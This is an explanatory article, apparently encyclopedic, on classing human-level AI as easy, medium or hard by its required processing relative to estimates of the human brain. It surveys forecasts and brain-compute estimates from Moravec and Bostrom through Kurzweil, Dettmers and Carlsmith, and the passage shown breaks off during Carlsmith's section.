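# Rating the difficulty of human-level AI by the processing it needs relative to the human brain

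## What the easy, medium and hard classes mean

One way to describe how hard it would be to build human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is to compare the processing it needs with the processing a human brain does. Human-level AI means a system that does the cognitive tasks people do, about as well as they do them. Building it counts as easy if the system needs far less processing than a brain, medium if it needs roughly as much, and hard if it needs far more, where "far" means by a factor of at least a thousand.

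The comparison grew out of forecasting. Computers have become faster at a fairly steady rate for decades, so anyone who knows how much processing a mind takes can estimate when an affordable machine will supply it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made his forecasts this way. People still disagree widely about how much is needed. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, much the same goal as human-level AI), discusses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that a human-level system running at human speed takes "ridiculously little compute". It also discusses a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that is orders of magnitude higher than the essay's own estimate.

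### Operations, rates and totals

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000 and six are a factor of a million. The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. The difference between the exponents of two such numbers is the number of orders of magnitude between them, so 1e15 is three orders of magnitude above 1e12.

Processing is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, counted across all the parts of a machine working at once. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second, against some 2 billion for a modern microprocessor. The microprocessor's clock speed is seven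 orders of magnitude higher, but the brain does far more things in parallel, so clock speed tells us little about how their processing compares.

A brain figure in FLOP/s estimates how fast a computer would have to be to match what the brain does, since neurons don't add decimal numbers themselves. *Moravec's paradox*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, puts it between 1e14 and 1e16 FLOP/s, similar to the raw speed of one H100, a chip Nvidia sells for AI work. A common central value is 1e15. The figure doesn't measure how fast a person calculates. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, which rates machines and minds by their power of ten, gives the human brain a 16, while a person doing sums with pencil and paper gets about minus two, or one operation every hundred seconds.

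AI developers also distinguish running compute from training compute. Running compute is the rate at which a finished system uses processing while it works, measured in FLOP/s. Training compute is the total processing used to produce the system, measured in FLOP. Most current systems are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting billions of numerical settings using a huge body of examples. Suppose a system runs at 1e15 FLOP/s and took 1e25 FLOP to train. One machine of 1e15 FLOP/s can run it at full speed but would have needed 1e10 seconds, a little over 300 years, to train it. A thousand such machines would have finished in about four months.

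The three classes rate how much compute a system needs to run. A system that can run on a desktop could therefore be rated easy even if training it would cost more than anyone could pay.

### Where the boundaries fall

The classes compare a program's processing requirement, which is the processing it needs to perform at human level and human speed, with the figure for the human brain. The labels are shorthand, and the boundaries between them are a matter of convention. A workable choice is to place the boundaries three orders of magnitude above and below the brain figure.

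| Class | Processing requirement | With a brain figure of 1e15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least three orders of magnitude below the brain figure | 1e12 FLOP/s or less |
| Medium | Within three orders of magnitude of it, above or below | Between 1e12 and 1e18 FLOP/s |
| Hard | At least three orders of magnitude above it | 1e18 FLOP/s or more |

Suppose the brain's processing is equivalent to 1e15 FLOP/s, a machine runs at the same speed, and memory is not a constraint. In the easy case, where the program needs 1e12 FLOP/s, the machine can run 1,000 human-level systems at once, the equivalent of a large firm's staff. In the medium case, where the program needs 1e15, the machine can run one. In the hard case, where it needs 1e19, running one system at full speed takes 10,000 machines. A single machine could still run it slowly, but an hour of thinking would take 10,000 hours, or nearly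 fourteen months.

The medium class spans a factor of a million. It has to be this wide because estimates of the brain's processing differ so much. *Building Safer AGI* cites a ceiling of about 1e17 operations per second from Bostrom, three orders of magnitude above the bottom of Epoch's range. If the classes were narrower, the rating would depend mostly on which brain estimate one picked. Even with wide classes, the estimate can still change the rating of cases near a boundary. For example, a requirement of 1e13 FLOP/s is medium against a brain estimate of 1e15 but easy against 1e16.

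*HEPP*, a page reproducing a passage from the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, is a close precedent for the scale. The letters stand for human equivalent processing power, and the page lists three possible amounts, each named after a person. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gets a rating of 16, on the view that AI will have to copy the brain at the level of its neurons. Moravec gets 13.5, because he thought better algorithms could do some of the brain's work with less processing. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, insisted that existing machines were adequate, and gets 11, the rating of a top-end PC of the time. (The ratings count operations or instructions per second rather than FLOP/s, but the difference hardly matters on a scale this coarse.) If Kurzweil's number is used for the brain, Minsky's position is well within the easy class and Moravec's is medium.

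The page also converts ratings into dates, assuming that Moore's law, the long-run trend of cheaper computing, adds 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade at a constant price. At that pace, the five orders of magnitude between Minsky's and Kurzweil's figures would take twenty years, and the three between the brain figure and either boundary would take about twelve.

*HEPP* has no class for AI that needs more processing than the brain. The page treats Kurzweil's number as the conservative baseline, the processing needed if every advance is made the hard way. There is some logic to this, because a brain figure estimates what it takes to match a brain, so if the figure is right, a program with about that requirement exists at least in principle. Human-level AI could still be hard for two reasons. The figure may be too low, perhaps because neurons do more than their firing rates suggest, or the programs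 people manage to write may be far less efficient than the one that would match the brain. An easy rating requires a program that needs much less processing than the brain does.

### Other senses of easy and hard

Computer scientists already use these words in a different sense. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the problem, and it usually ignores constant factors. A method whose number of steps grows with the square of the input size stays in the same complexity class even if each step needs a million times more processing. On a scale based on estimates of the brain's processing, the same increase could move a program from easy to hard.

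Growth rates matter for some questions about AI. The essayist Gwern quotes an argument from the writer Ramez Naam that assumes the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of how intelligent it is. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 1.41 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Whether or not this is right, it concerns the step beyond a first system and leaves open how many FLOP/s the first system needs. In *Benchmarking the human brain against computational architectures*, van Valkenhoef, Schuman and Walther (2023) gave people computational problems of increasing size and compared their efficiency with complexity classes. A brain-inspired computer design with a limited field of view and added noise came close to the human results. The experiment measured how performance changes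 with problem size and treated the brain as a black box, so it also leaves open how many FLOP/s a first system needs.

Some people suspect that intelligence involves NP-hard problems, for which the number of steps in every known method explodes as the problem grows. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) argues that brains cannot solve difficult instances of these problems either, and that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain efficiently, given models of its circuits. "Efficiently" here describes only how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so the simulation could still be slower than the brain by many orders of magnitude. The paper also says that some brain circuits might need special hardware to respond in reasonable time. An AI could therefore count as efficient in complexity theory and still be hard in the sense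 of the table above.

The closest match in wording is Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, which defines three classes of problems. Yampolskiy imagines a function, the Human Oracle, that can compute anything the combined minds of all people can compute, and calls any problem it can solve an AI problem. An AI problem is AI-complete if every other AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is AI-hard if a computer with ready answers to it could solve some AI-complete problem in polynomial time. A problem is AI-easy if a computer with ready answers to some AI problem could solve it in polynomial time.

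Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing Test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. His proof is that an examiner can ask any question that people can answer, so the test can include every AI problem. Chess is not AI-complete, because a starting position can hold only limited information. Programming is AI-hard, since a perfect programmer could write a program that passes the Turing Test, but it is not AI-complete, because people cannot do some programming assignments.

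These definitions describe how problems convert into one another and don't specify any amount of processing. The classes also overlap. Every AI problem reduces to itself, so the Turing Test is AI-easy, AI-hard and AI-complete at once. *Building Safer AGI* treats the Turing Test as AI-complete and separately uses the brain to estimate how much computing power passing it would take. In *AI-Complete*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Alex_Altair and Costanza R note that people mostly use "AI-complete" more loosely, to convey that a problem is difficult in some qualitative way.

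"Easy" has another meaning in the debate over Moravec's paradox, where it describes skills that come readily to people or to machines. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) discusses the paradox, which is Moravec's observation that computers can match adults at intelligence tests or checkers with comparative ease, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility is difficult or impossible.

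### What the scale takes for granted

A rating on the scale is only as good as five assumptions behind it.

1. Intelligence is a matter of computation. If the brain relies on something other than computation, then no number of FLOP/s will replace it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that published a long report on the brain's computing power, grants at the outset that sufficiently powerful computers can do any cognitive task the brain can, and only then asks how powerful they must be. Most work on the subject has to start the same way.

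2. Intelligence is one quantity. The scale assigns a single requirement to everything people do with their minds. Moravec's own estimates for separate tasks, which *Natural Language Processing* (1996) lists, cover an enormous range. Following a white line in perfect light takes about 1e6 instructions per second, grandmaster chess 1e10, human vision 1e12 and the whole brain 1e13. On those numbers chess is easy, exactly three orders of magnitude below the brain, and vision is medium. A machine could then have ample power for a game that most people find difficult and too little for something they do without effort.

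3. The processing requirement is fixed. Strictly, a requirement belongs to a program, and a better program needs less. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, rates natural and artificial thinkers by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour, which is a floor that the first working program may miss by a long way. *Thoughts on hardware* takes up the objection that the earliest human-level systems will barely reach that level on the world's biggest computer clusters, and that this is what should concern us, however efficient their successors become. If so, human-level AI could be hard in the year it arrives and easy some years later, with no change in the brain.

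4. The brain is a fair reference point. Yudkowsky disputed this on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Yudkowsky, in *Human-level software crossover date*, wrote that the software AI needs is not even vaguely analogous to the brain's, and guessed that general intelligence would take 15 to 40 separate systems where others might count 100. He attached the warning to his own contribution to the search for a date. The comparison is awkward from the other side as well. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) considers the complaint that AI systems get their results with vastly more resources than a brain, and responds that the two are not straightforward to compare, given the brain's more than 80 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

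5. Someone will find the program once the hardware exists. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, describes two possibilities. Perhaps the brain uses simple algorithmic ideas, and human-level AI follows almost as soon as a large project can afford the computing power. Or perhaps enough hardware to simulate a brain is basically irrelevant. Forecasts that read a date for AI off a hardware curve need something like Grace's optimistic case. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a critical essay, parodies the step by having an imagined Moravec go from a brain figure of 1e13 operations per second to strong AI around 2010. The real Moravec was more careful, at least in an essay for Edge, where he allowed that the most efficient programs with human intelligence might need many times the power of a PC, and that devising them "might be superhumanly difficult". Those are separate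 difficulties, and the three classes measure only the need for power.

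## 1976 to 2012: hardware as the main obstacle, and the doubt about software

In May 1976 Hans Moravec, then at Stanford's AI laboratory, argued that his colleagues had misread their disappointing results. Many of them were looking for the laws of intelligence while working on computers with about a millionth of the power of a human brain. Moravec (1976) compared this to early attempts at flight in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. An aircraft with a weak engine is very hard to design, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and once something is in the air its builders can improve it.

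Moravec reached the factor of a million in two ways. First, he assumed at the time that the brain had 40 billion neurons that could each switch a thousand times a second, or 4e13 changes a second in total. A PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, managed at most 1e7 on a comparable measure. Second, he estimated that the human visual system applies about a thousand layers of simple operations to a million-point image ten times a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to one image, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He reduced this factor to 100,000, partly because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the image. He expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper within ten years, so that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a brain by about 1986.

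A rebuttal followed within three weeks. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is an unsigned note from the computer files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. Its author doubted that even a billion times more power would be enough with the ideas then current, and thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. The note's best objection concerns vision. By Moravec's numbers, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to do everything the visual system does to one image. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If power were all that was missing, he should have been able to show a slow version of human vision, and he had not.

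Moravec's essay gives the partial answer that researchers need computing power to experiment. When each image took two days to process, they could try fewer than 200 a year, and most first attempts fail. But this means that slow hardware hinders the search for the program, which is a different claim from saying that the program is known and merely runs slowly.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's best-known estimate starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina unusually well, and roboticists had written programs that do a similar job, so he could count the instructions those programs needed. He measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He reasoned as follows in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998).

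1. The retina sends its output along about a million nerve fibres. Each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, so one image yields a million detections.
2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 1e7 detections a second.
3. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1e9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
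4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 1e14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass the brain figure within a decade. He didn't think anyone would use them for AI, because machines costing tens of millions of dollars had more valuable uses than imitating one person. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. His 1988 book *Mind Children*

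 used a lower brain figure, about 1e13, which the parody in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* ties to a date around 2010. The tenfold difference shifts the date by only a little over three years if computers double in power every year, as Moravec believed they were doing by the late 1990s.

Most of the uncertainty is in the fourth step, which assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the essay, preferred to count neurons. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which lowers the estimate to between 1e12 and 1e13. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small, although this count makes it smaller still. He also tried a separate method, counting signals between columns of neurons in the cortex, and got 1e16. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide because two small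 neurons can evolve as easily as one large one, but he admitted that he couldn't tell whether the retina computes more or less densely than the rest of the brain. The estimates span four orders of magnitude, enough to move a program from the middle of the medium class into another class.

Moravec offered chess as a check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips that did the work of a computer running at 3e12 instructions a second. That is a thirtieth of the brain figure, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the fraction depends on how good the program is. In a 2013 review of AI forecasting, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted that the program Deep Junior had matched Deep Blue's level in 2003 with 1.5e10 instructions a second. By the same reasoning, Kasparov would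 have been using about 1/6,700 of his brainpower. Against a brain figure of 1e14, championship chess had gone from medium to easy in six years because people had written better software.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

If hardware was the obstacle, Moravec had to explain why AI had moved so slowly while computers improved so fast. He answered that AI researchers hadn't been using faster computers. General computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, which he rated as barely insect level. Funding fell and the number of research groups rose, so laboratories used the gains to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. They moved from computers costing millions of dollars in the 1960s to a $100,000 Vax in the early 1980s and a $10,000 workstation a few years later. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer provided 1 MIPS, and there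 was no reason to buy anything cheaper. The power available to individual programs then doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

Moravec matched this history to what programs could do. At 10 MIPS a vision program could follow a complicated grey patch, as a smart bomb does, and at 100 it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text became good in the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Mobile robots that couldn't reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across country a decade later. Chess programs avoided the freeze because computer companies lent their best machines for chess. They improved steadily for forty years as the number of move sequences they explored rose ten-million-fold.

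These correlations are real, but Moravec chose the examples. The economist Robin Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they expected processor speed to be the limit there. They had worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was a program's store of knowledge, and Moravec's examples couldn't show that faster machines would help with those. Hanson also asked whether, if computing power was the bottleneck, the field should dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

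Moravec assumed that human-level AI needs 1e8 MIPS, that an ordinary workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have to wait until year 20 for enough computing power. If their employer kept only ten of them and gave each a $10 million supercomputer, those ten would have it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in fourteen years, because discoveries depend on luck, and luck depends on having enough people trying. On his account, hardware sets the earliest possible date, but researchers still have to make the discoveries.

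### Less processing, more design

Moravec saw in 1976 that programming is easier when the program can use more processing power. A program in a high-level language is quicker to write than one in machine code, but it might need 10 to 100 times the computing power for the same job. He later applied this idea to the brain in *Ripples and Puddles*, his essay for Edge.

Moravec's retina figure assumes a program that replaces each group of a few hundred neurons with an efficient routine. Programmers could instead copy the brain neuron by neuron. That would take more processing, perhaps a great deal more, but they wouldn't have to work out what any group of neurons is for. Given a good model of a neuron and a wiring diagram, the job would be enormous but fairly straightforward. They could also try to capture thought abstractly, ignoring the brain's circuits. Such a program might run on an ordinary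 computer, but they would have to find it among a far larger range of possible programs, and Moravec acknowledged that this might take "lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses".

Two hypothetical programs do everything people do, equally well. One, called Copy, simulates every neuron in a scanned brain and needs 1e19 FLOP/s. The other, called Theory, rests on a deep understanding of how thinking works and needs 1e11. If the human brain is estimated at 1e15 FLOP/s, Copy is rated hard because it needs more processing than the brain, and Theory is rated easy because it needs less. But Theory may well be harder to write. Copy takes microscopes, money and patience, while Theory takes an insight that nobody has and that a faster computer doesn't supply. If a program like Theory is possible, human-level AI is easy by this measure, even if no one finds the program for three hundred years.

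Thinking harder about a problem may not greatly reduce the processing needed to solve it, but the reduction can be huge when people understand the problem well. MIRI cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors account for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

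Moravec expected a commercial robot industry to develop machines comparable to insects, then reptiles, then mammals, with market competition determining which designs survived. He thought humanlike computing power was thirty years away and that no great intellectual leaps would be necessary.

### Bostrom's range and the missing software

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 1e14 as the low end of a range and calculated the high end by counting the signals at every synapse, or connection between neurons. The brain has about 1e11 neurons with about 5,000 synapses each. Signals cross a synapse about 100 times a second and carry perhaps 5 bits. These figures multiply to 2.5e17, which Bostrom gave as 1e17 operations per second. He thought the true value couldn't be much higher, but might be much lower because many neurons seem to fire together just to make a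 signal detectable above the noise.

If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for such machines. Bostrom saw that to manage with the low figure, 1e14, programmers must replace each block of about a thousand neurons with something simpler that does the same work. They may not learn how until they have built a whole artificial brain using more computing power, so human-level AI could exist before the more efficient program does.

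Bostrom wanted to create the software by copying the brain's principles and letting the machine learn as a child does. It would need learning rules, a suitable initial structure and a stream of experience. Cameras and microphones could provide the experience, and he guessed that the brain uses very few learning rules, maybe only two or three. He worried more about the initial structure, because if each mental ability depends on its own intricate inborn circuit, researchers would have to decipher them all.

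Bostrom thought the evidence was against the cortex having much detailed knowledge built in. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same from region to region, and humans split from other apes too recently for evolution to have written much detailed knowledge into the new parts. He concluded that AI researchers might need only a modest amount of neuroscience, and offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years, which meant 2012. The evidence supports a flexible learner better than it supports that date. He also judged that backpropagation, a standard method for training neural networks, worked poorly beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train networks with billions of adjustable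 settings.

The hardware part of the forecast proved correct. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6e14 operations a second, beyond Moravec's figure and inside the predicted window, but he knew of no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Yudkowsky later cited failed dates of this kind as evidence against the whole method. They show that a machine as powerful as the estimate isn't enough for human-level AI, but they don't show whether the estimate was too low or the software was missing. In 2008 Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent.

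### Putting numbers on ignorance

The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, built an online questionnaire called The Uncertain Future to let people make forecasts while being open about how little they knew. On its introductory page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the designers complained that most futurism tells a single story. They asked users to enter a range of uncertainty for each answer, and the software worked out what those ranges implied about the date of human-level AI. Their model had four parts: whether such AI is possible at all, how long it would take if nothing unusual happened, how a catastrophe would change that, and how a technology for boosting human brains would change it.

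A much cruder version with Bostrom's dates shows how uncertainties about hardware and design combine. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a requirement of 1e14 and one of 1e17, with computing power doubling every 18 months, so that the hardware arrives in 2008 or 2024. They also give equal odds to the software being ready at once and to its taking another thirty years. If the two are independent, human-level AI arrives in 2008, 2024, 2038 or 2054, each with a probability of 25 per cent. The difference of three orders of magnitude in the processing requirement moves the date by sixteen years, and the difference in software moves it by thirty. A real questionnaire lets users draw smooth curves, but it combines their guesses in the same way, and the result is no more reliable than those guesses. MIRI itself later called The Uncertain Future a "simple toy model".

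Most of the doubt about software concerns how much there is to discover. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, asked whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as in physics, or whether intelligence is a collection of special tricks. They quote McCarthy's half-joking estimate that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". On the opposing view, the mind is like a Swiss army knife, and AI will improve only as people add tools one at a time.

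If a few insights are enough to create human-level AI, a conceptual breakthrough could produce it with little warning, and hardware trends would be little help in predicting when. If it takes a mass of detail, progress should be gradual, and researchers will probably copy much of the detail from the brain.

Salamon and colleagues found arguments on both sides. Some learning programs that fit in 100 lines of Python would, given unlimited computing power and enough data, predict any source at least as well as any other program could. These programs are the opposite of Theory, because they are trivial to write and impossible to run. They prove that general learning can have a simple description, but not that an efficient version does. Another theorem shows that no learning method beats the others across every possible world, so a mind that learns well must make assumptions that suit the world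 it lives in. The theorem doesn't establish how many assumptions it needs or how specific they must be.

Salamon and colleagues' best evidence comes from brain size. If intelligence were a mass of unrelated tricks, extra brain tissue would be of little use by itself, just as simple edits to the first half of a phone book won't produce the numbers in the second half. But larger brains are associated with greater intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. This favours the view that intelligence rests on general principles. It also fits Moravec's view that computing power matters, since on this reading evolution increased intelligence by adding more of the same hardware. Salamon and colleagues claimed only that the evidence weakly favours simple principles, and called it "extremely preliminary".

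### What evolution shows about difficulty

Moravec was also optimistic about designing intelligence because evolution had produced it without any understanding. He liked the example of the octopus, whose ancestors split from ours before either had much of a brain. In one film he described, an octopus works out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. He reasoned that if blind trial and error had produced clever animals several times, engineers could surely do it too.

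Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments from evolution. One is that the problem can't be extremely difficult if evolution solved it. The other is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer, replacing design effort with raw processing. To test the second, they estimated the processing it would need. The world's animals have about 1e25 neurons, and nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. Simulating all of that in one year would take between 1e31 and 1e44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is. (Their inputs seem to give a low end nearer 1e34, which would make the task harder.) The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 1e16 FLOP/s, and even a century of Moore's law wouldn't close the gap.

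Engineers could search for intelligence more efficiently than evolution, which isn't directed at intelligence and mostly works on other things, such as immune systems. This might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of processing, and Shulman and Bostrom had no good way to tell which. These figures are for finding a program, so they have no direct bearing on its class, since the brain that evolution found needs only a brain's worth of processing to run, however much the search took.

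The argument from problem difficulty has a subtler weakness. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Anyone who can ask how hard intelligence is to evolve lives where it did evolve, so our existence by itself may not show that the task was easy. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect and disagree about how to correct for it.

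Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. You find yourself in one of the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. You would be certain to get one of those rooms after heads but would have only a 1 per cent chance after tails, so you should think heads 100 times as likely. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is itself evidence for tails, which creates 100 times as many people, and the two effects cancel out.

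The Self-Indication Assumption almost rules out the possibility that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, because so few observers would then exist. This helps the case for AI, but it draws a strong factual conclusion from almost no facts, and many people won't accept that. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we can't learn anything about the difficulty from the fact that humans evolved, so we have to look at events that weren't necessary for our existence.

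Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, crows or elephants, yet all three evolved. The last common ancestor that crows and elephants share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so the evolution of complex learning and tool use from a primitive nervous system probably didn't require extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited neurons from that ancestor, and the evolution of neurons could itself have been a great stroke of luck. In a set of slides on the same subject, Shulman also lists the possibility that the hard step is from the intelligence of a chimp, crow or octopus to that of a human.

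The timing of evolution gives a little evidence about how many improbable steps our ancestors passed. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. Among those burglars, the very hard locks all take about the same time on average, however hard each one is, and about as much time is left at the end. Earth has perhaps a billion years of habitability left after some four billion years of evolution, which suggests that our ancestors passed only a handful of extremely unlikely steps, probably fewer than eight. Such steps are unlikely to fall close together, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'. That is evidence against a long series of improbable inventions in the recent human past, though even one could be the step that AI researchers don't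 know how to repeat.

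## 2005 to 2020: estimates of the brain's processing power

By 1998 Moravec and Bostrom had estimated the brain's processing power at between 1e14 and 1e17 operations a second. By 2020, despite two more decades of neuroscience, published estimates ranged from 1e12 to 1e43, mostly because researchers disagreed about how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to reproduce.

### Kurzweil's figures

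Kurzweil published several estimates of the brain's processing power in 2005, and Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, traced their sources. Two of them are based on programs that imitate a small part of the brain. Lloyd Watts and his colleagues had reproduced how the brain locates sounds, and Kurzweil scaled their program up to get 1e14 calculations a second for the whole brain. A team at the University of Texas had simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Their simulation needed about 10,000 calculations a second for each neuron, which gives 1e15 for a whole brain of 1e11 neurons.

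Kurzweil also counted connections. He took 1e11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 1e14 in all, and assumed that a connection resets in five milliseconds and so can act 200 times a second. This makes 2e16 events a second, which he gave as about 1e16, the same power of ten as his rating in *HEPP*. For a simulation close enough to preserve someone's personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover the ways signals interact inside a neuron before it fires, and reached an upper bound of 1e19 calculations a second. This factor of 1,000 accounts for three of the five orders of magnitude that his numbers span.

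### How much detail to copy

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom made this choice explicit in a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means running a scanned brain as a program, like Copy in the previous section. They estimated the processing needed for a series of increasingly detailed models, and Carlsmith's review includes these five.

| What the model tracks | Processing needed in real time |
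|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 FLOP/s |
| Firing of individual neurons | 1e18 FLOP/s |
| Chemistry of each cell's metabolism | 1e25 FLOP/s |
| States of protein complexes | 1e27 FLOP/s |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 FLOP/s |

Nobody knows which level of detail is enough. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, the consensus fell between individual firing and cell metabolism, two levels whose processing estimates differ by seven orders of magnitude. The people who attend such a workshop are also not a random sample. The estimate for each level is rough too. Carlsmith noticed that the method Sandberg and Bostrom used for other levels would give about 1e19 FLOP per second for individual firing (1e15 parts, 10 FLOP each, 1,000 updates a second), but their chart lists 1e18.

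Simulating a system can also take far more processing than the system itself performs. Carlsmith's example is the V100, an Nvidia chip with 2e10 transistors that runs at about 1e9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2e19 FLOP/s. The V100 performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. An estimate for the brain based on counting proteins or molecules could be too high for the same reason, and by a larger factor. An estimate can also be too low if the model leaves out something the brain uses.

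### Dettmers and the complicated neuron

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2015 blog post that Kurzweil's count was far too low because it treated neurons as simple relays. He focused on dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its signals. A dendrite can produce its own electrical spikes, which amplify the signals in neighbouring branches and may set off the whole neuron. Dettmers wrote that researchers first measured these spikes well enough in 2013 to show that they matter for processing information. He compared such a neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that recognises images by passing small grids of numbers across them.

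He based the filter sizes on anatomy. A granule cell, the most common neuron in the cerebellum, has about four dendrites, which he modelled with three branches each. He used five time steps because the brain takes 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, or about two to six frames of video. The filter for a granule cell has 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 entries. The filter for a Purkinje cell, which receives about 100,000 connections from granule cells, has 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000 entries. Using counts of about 50 billion granule cells and 100 million Purkinje cells, he estimated the brain's processing power at 1.075e21 FLOP/s.

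Dettmers called this a lower bound. He had left out signals that travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites, which might almost double the total. He had also left out direct electrical connections between neurons, the proteins and genes that neurons switch on and off, and the brain's non-neuronal cells. The fastest computer of 2013 reached 0.58e15 FLOP/s on his measure of practical performance, so by his estimate the brain was nearly two million times faster. He concluded that a technological singularity, the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Kurzweil predicts, was unlikely this century.

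The estimate is given to four digits but is much less exact than that. Dettmers acknowledged that the mathematical method used in brain simulations, which takes far less processing than convolution, reproduces the activity of real neurons well enough. He chose convolution because a convolutional model can learn. That is a sensible reason to prefer a model, but part of the 1e21 therefore comes from his choice of method and is little evidence about neurons.

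He also attributed almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum. It has about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, but Carlsmith estimates that it makes up roughly 10 per cent of the brain's mass and uses less than 10 per cent of its energy. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some of them reportedly have only mild intellectual problems, though others are severely affected. If the cerebellum did almost all of the brain's computation, the mildly affected people should do much worse.

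### Carlsmith's count of signals

Joseph Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for his report on how many FLOP/s would be enough to do every cognitive task that a human brain can do. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a shorter account of the work, he compares the question to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You can study the steel bridge and work out that 100,000 bricks would do the same job without knowing whether a cleverer design needs only 20,000.

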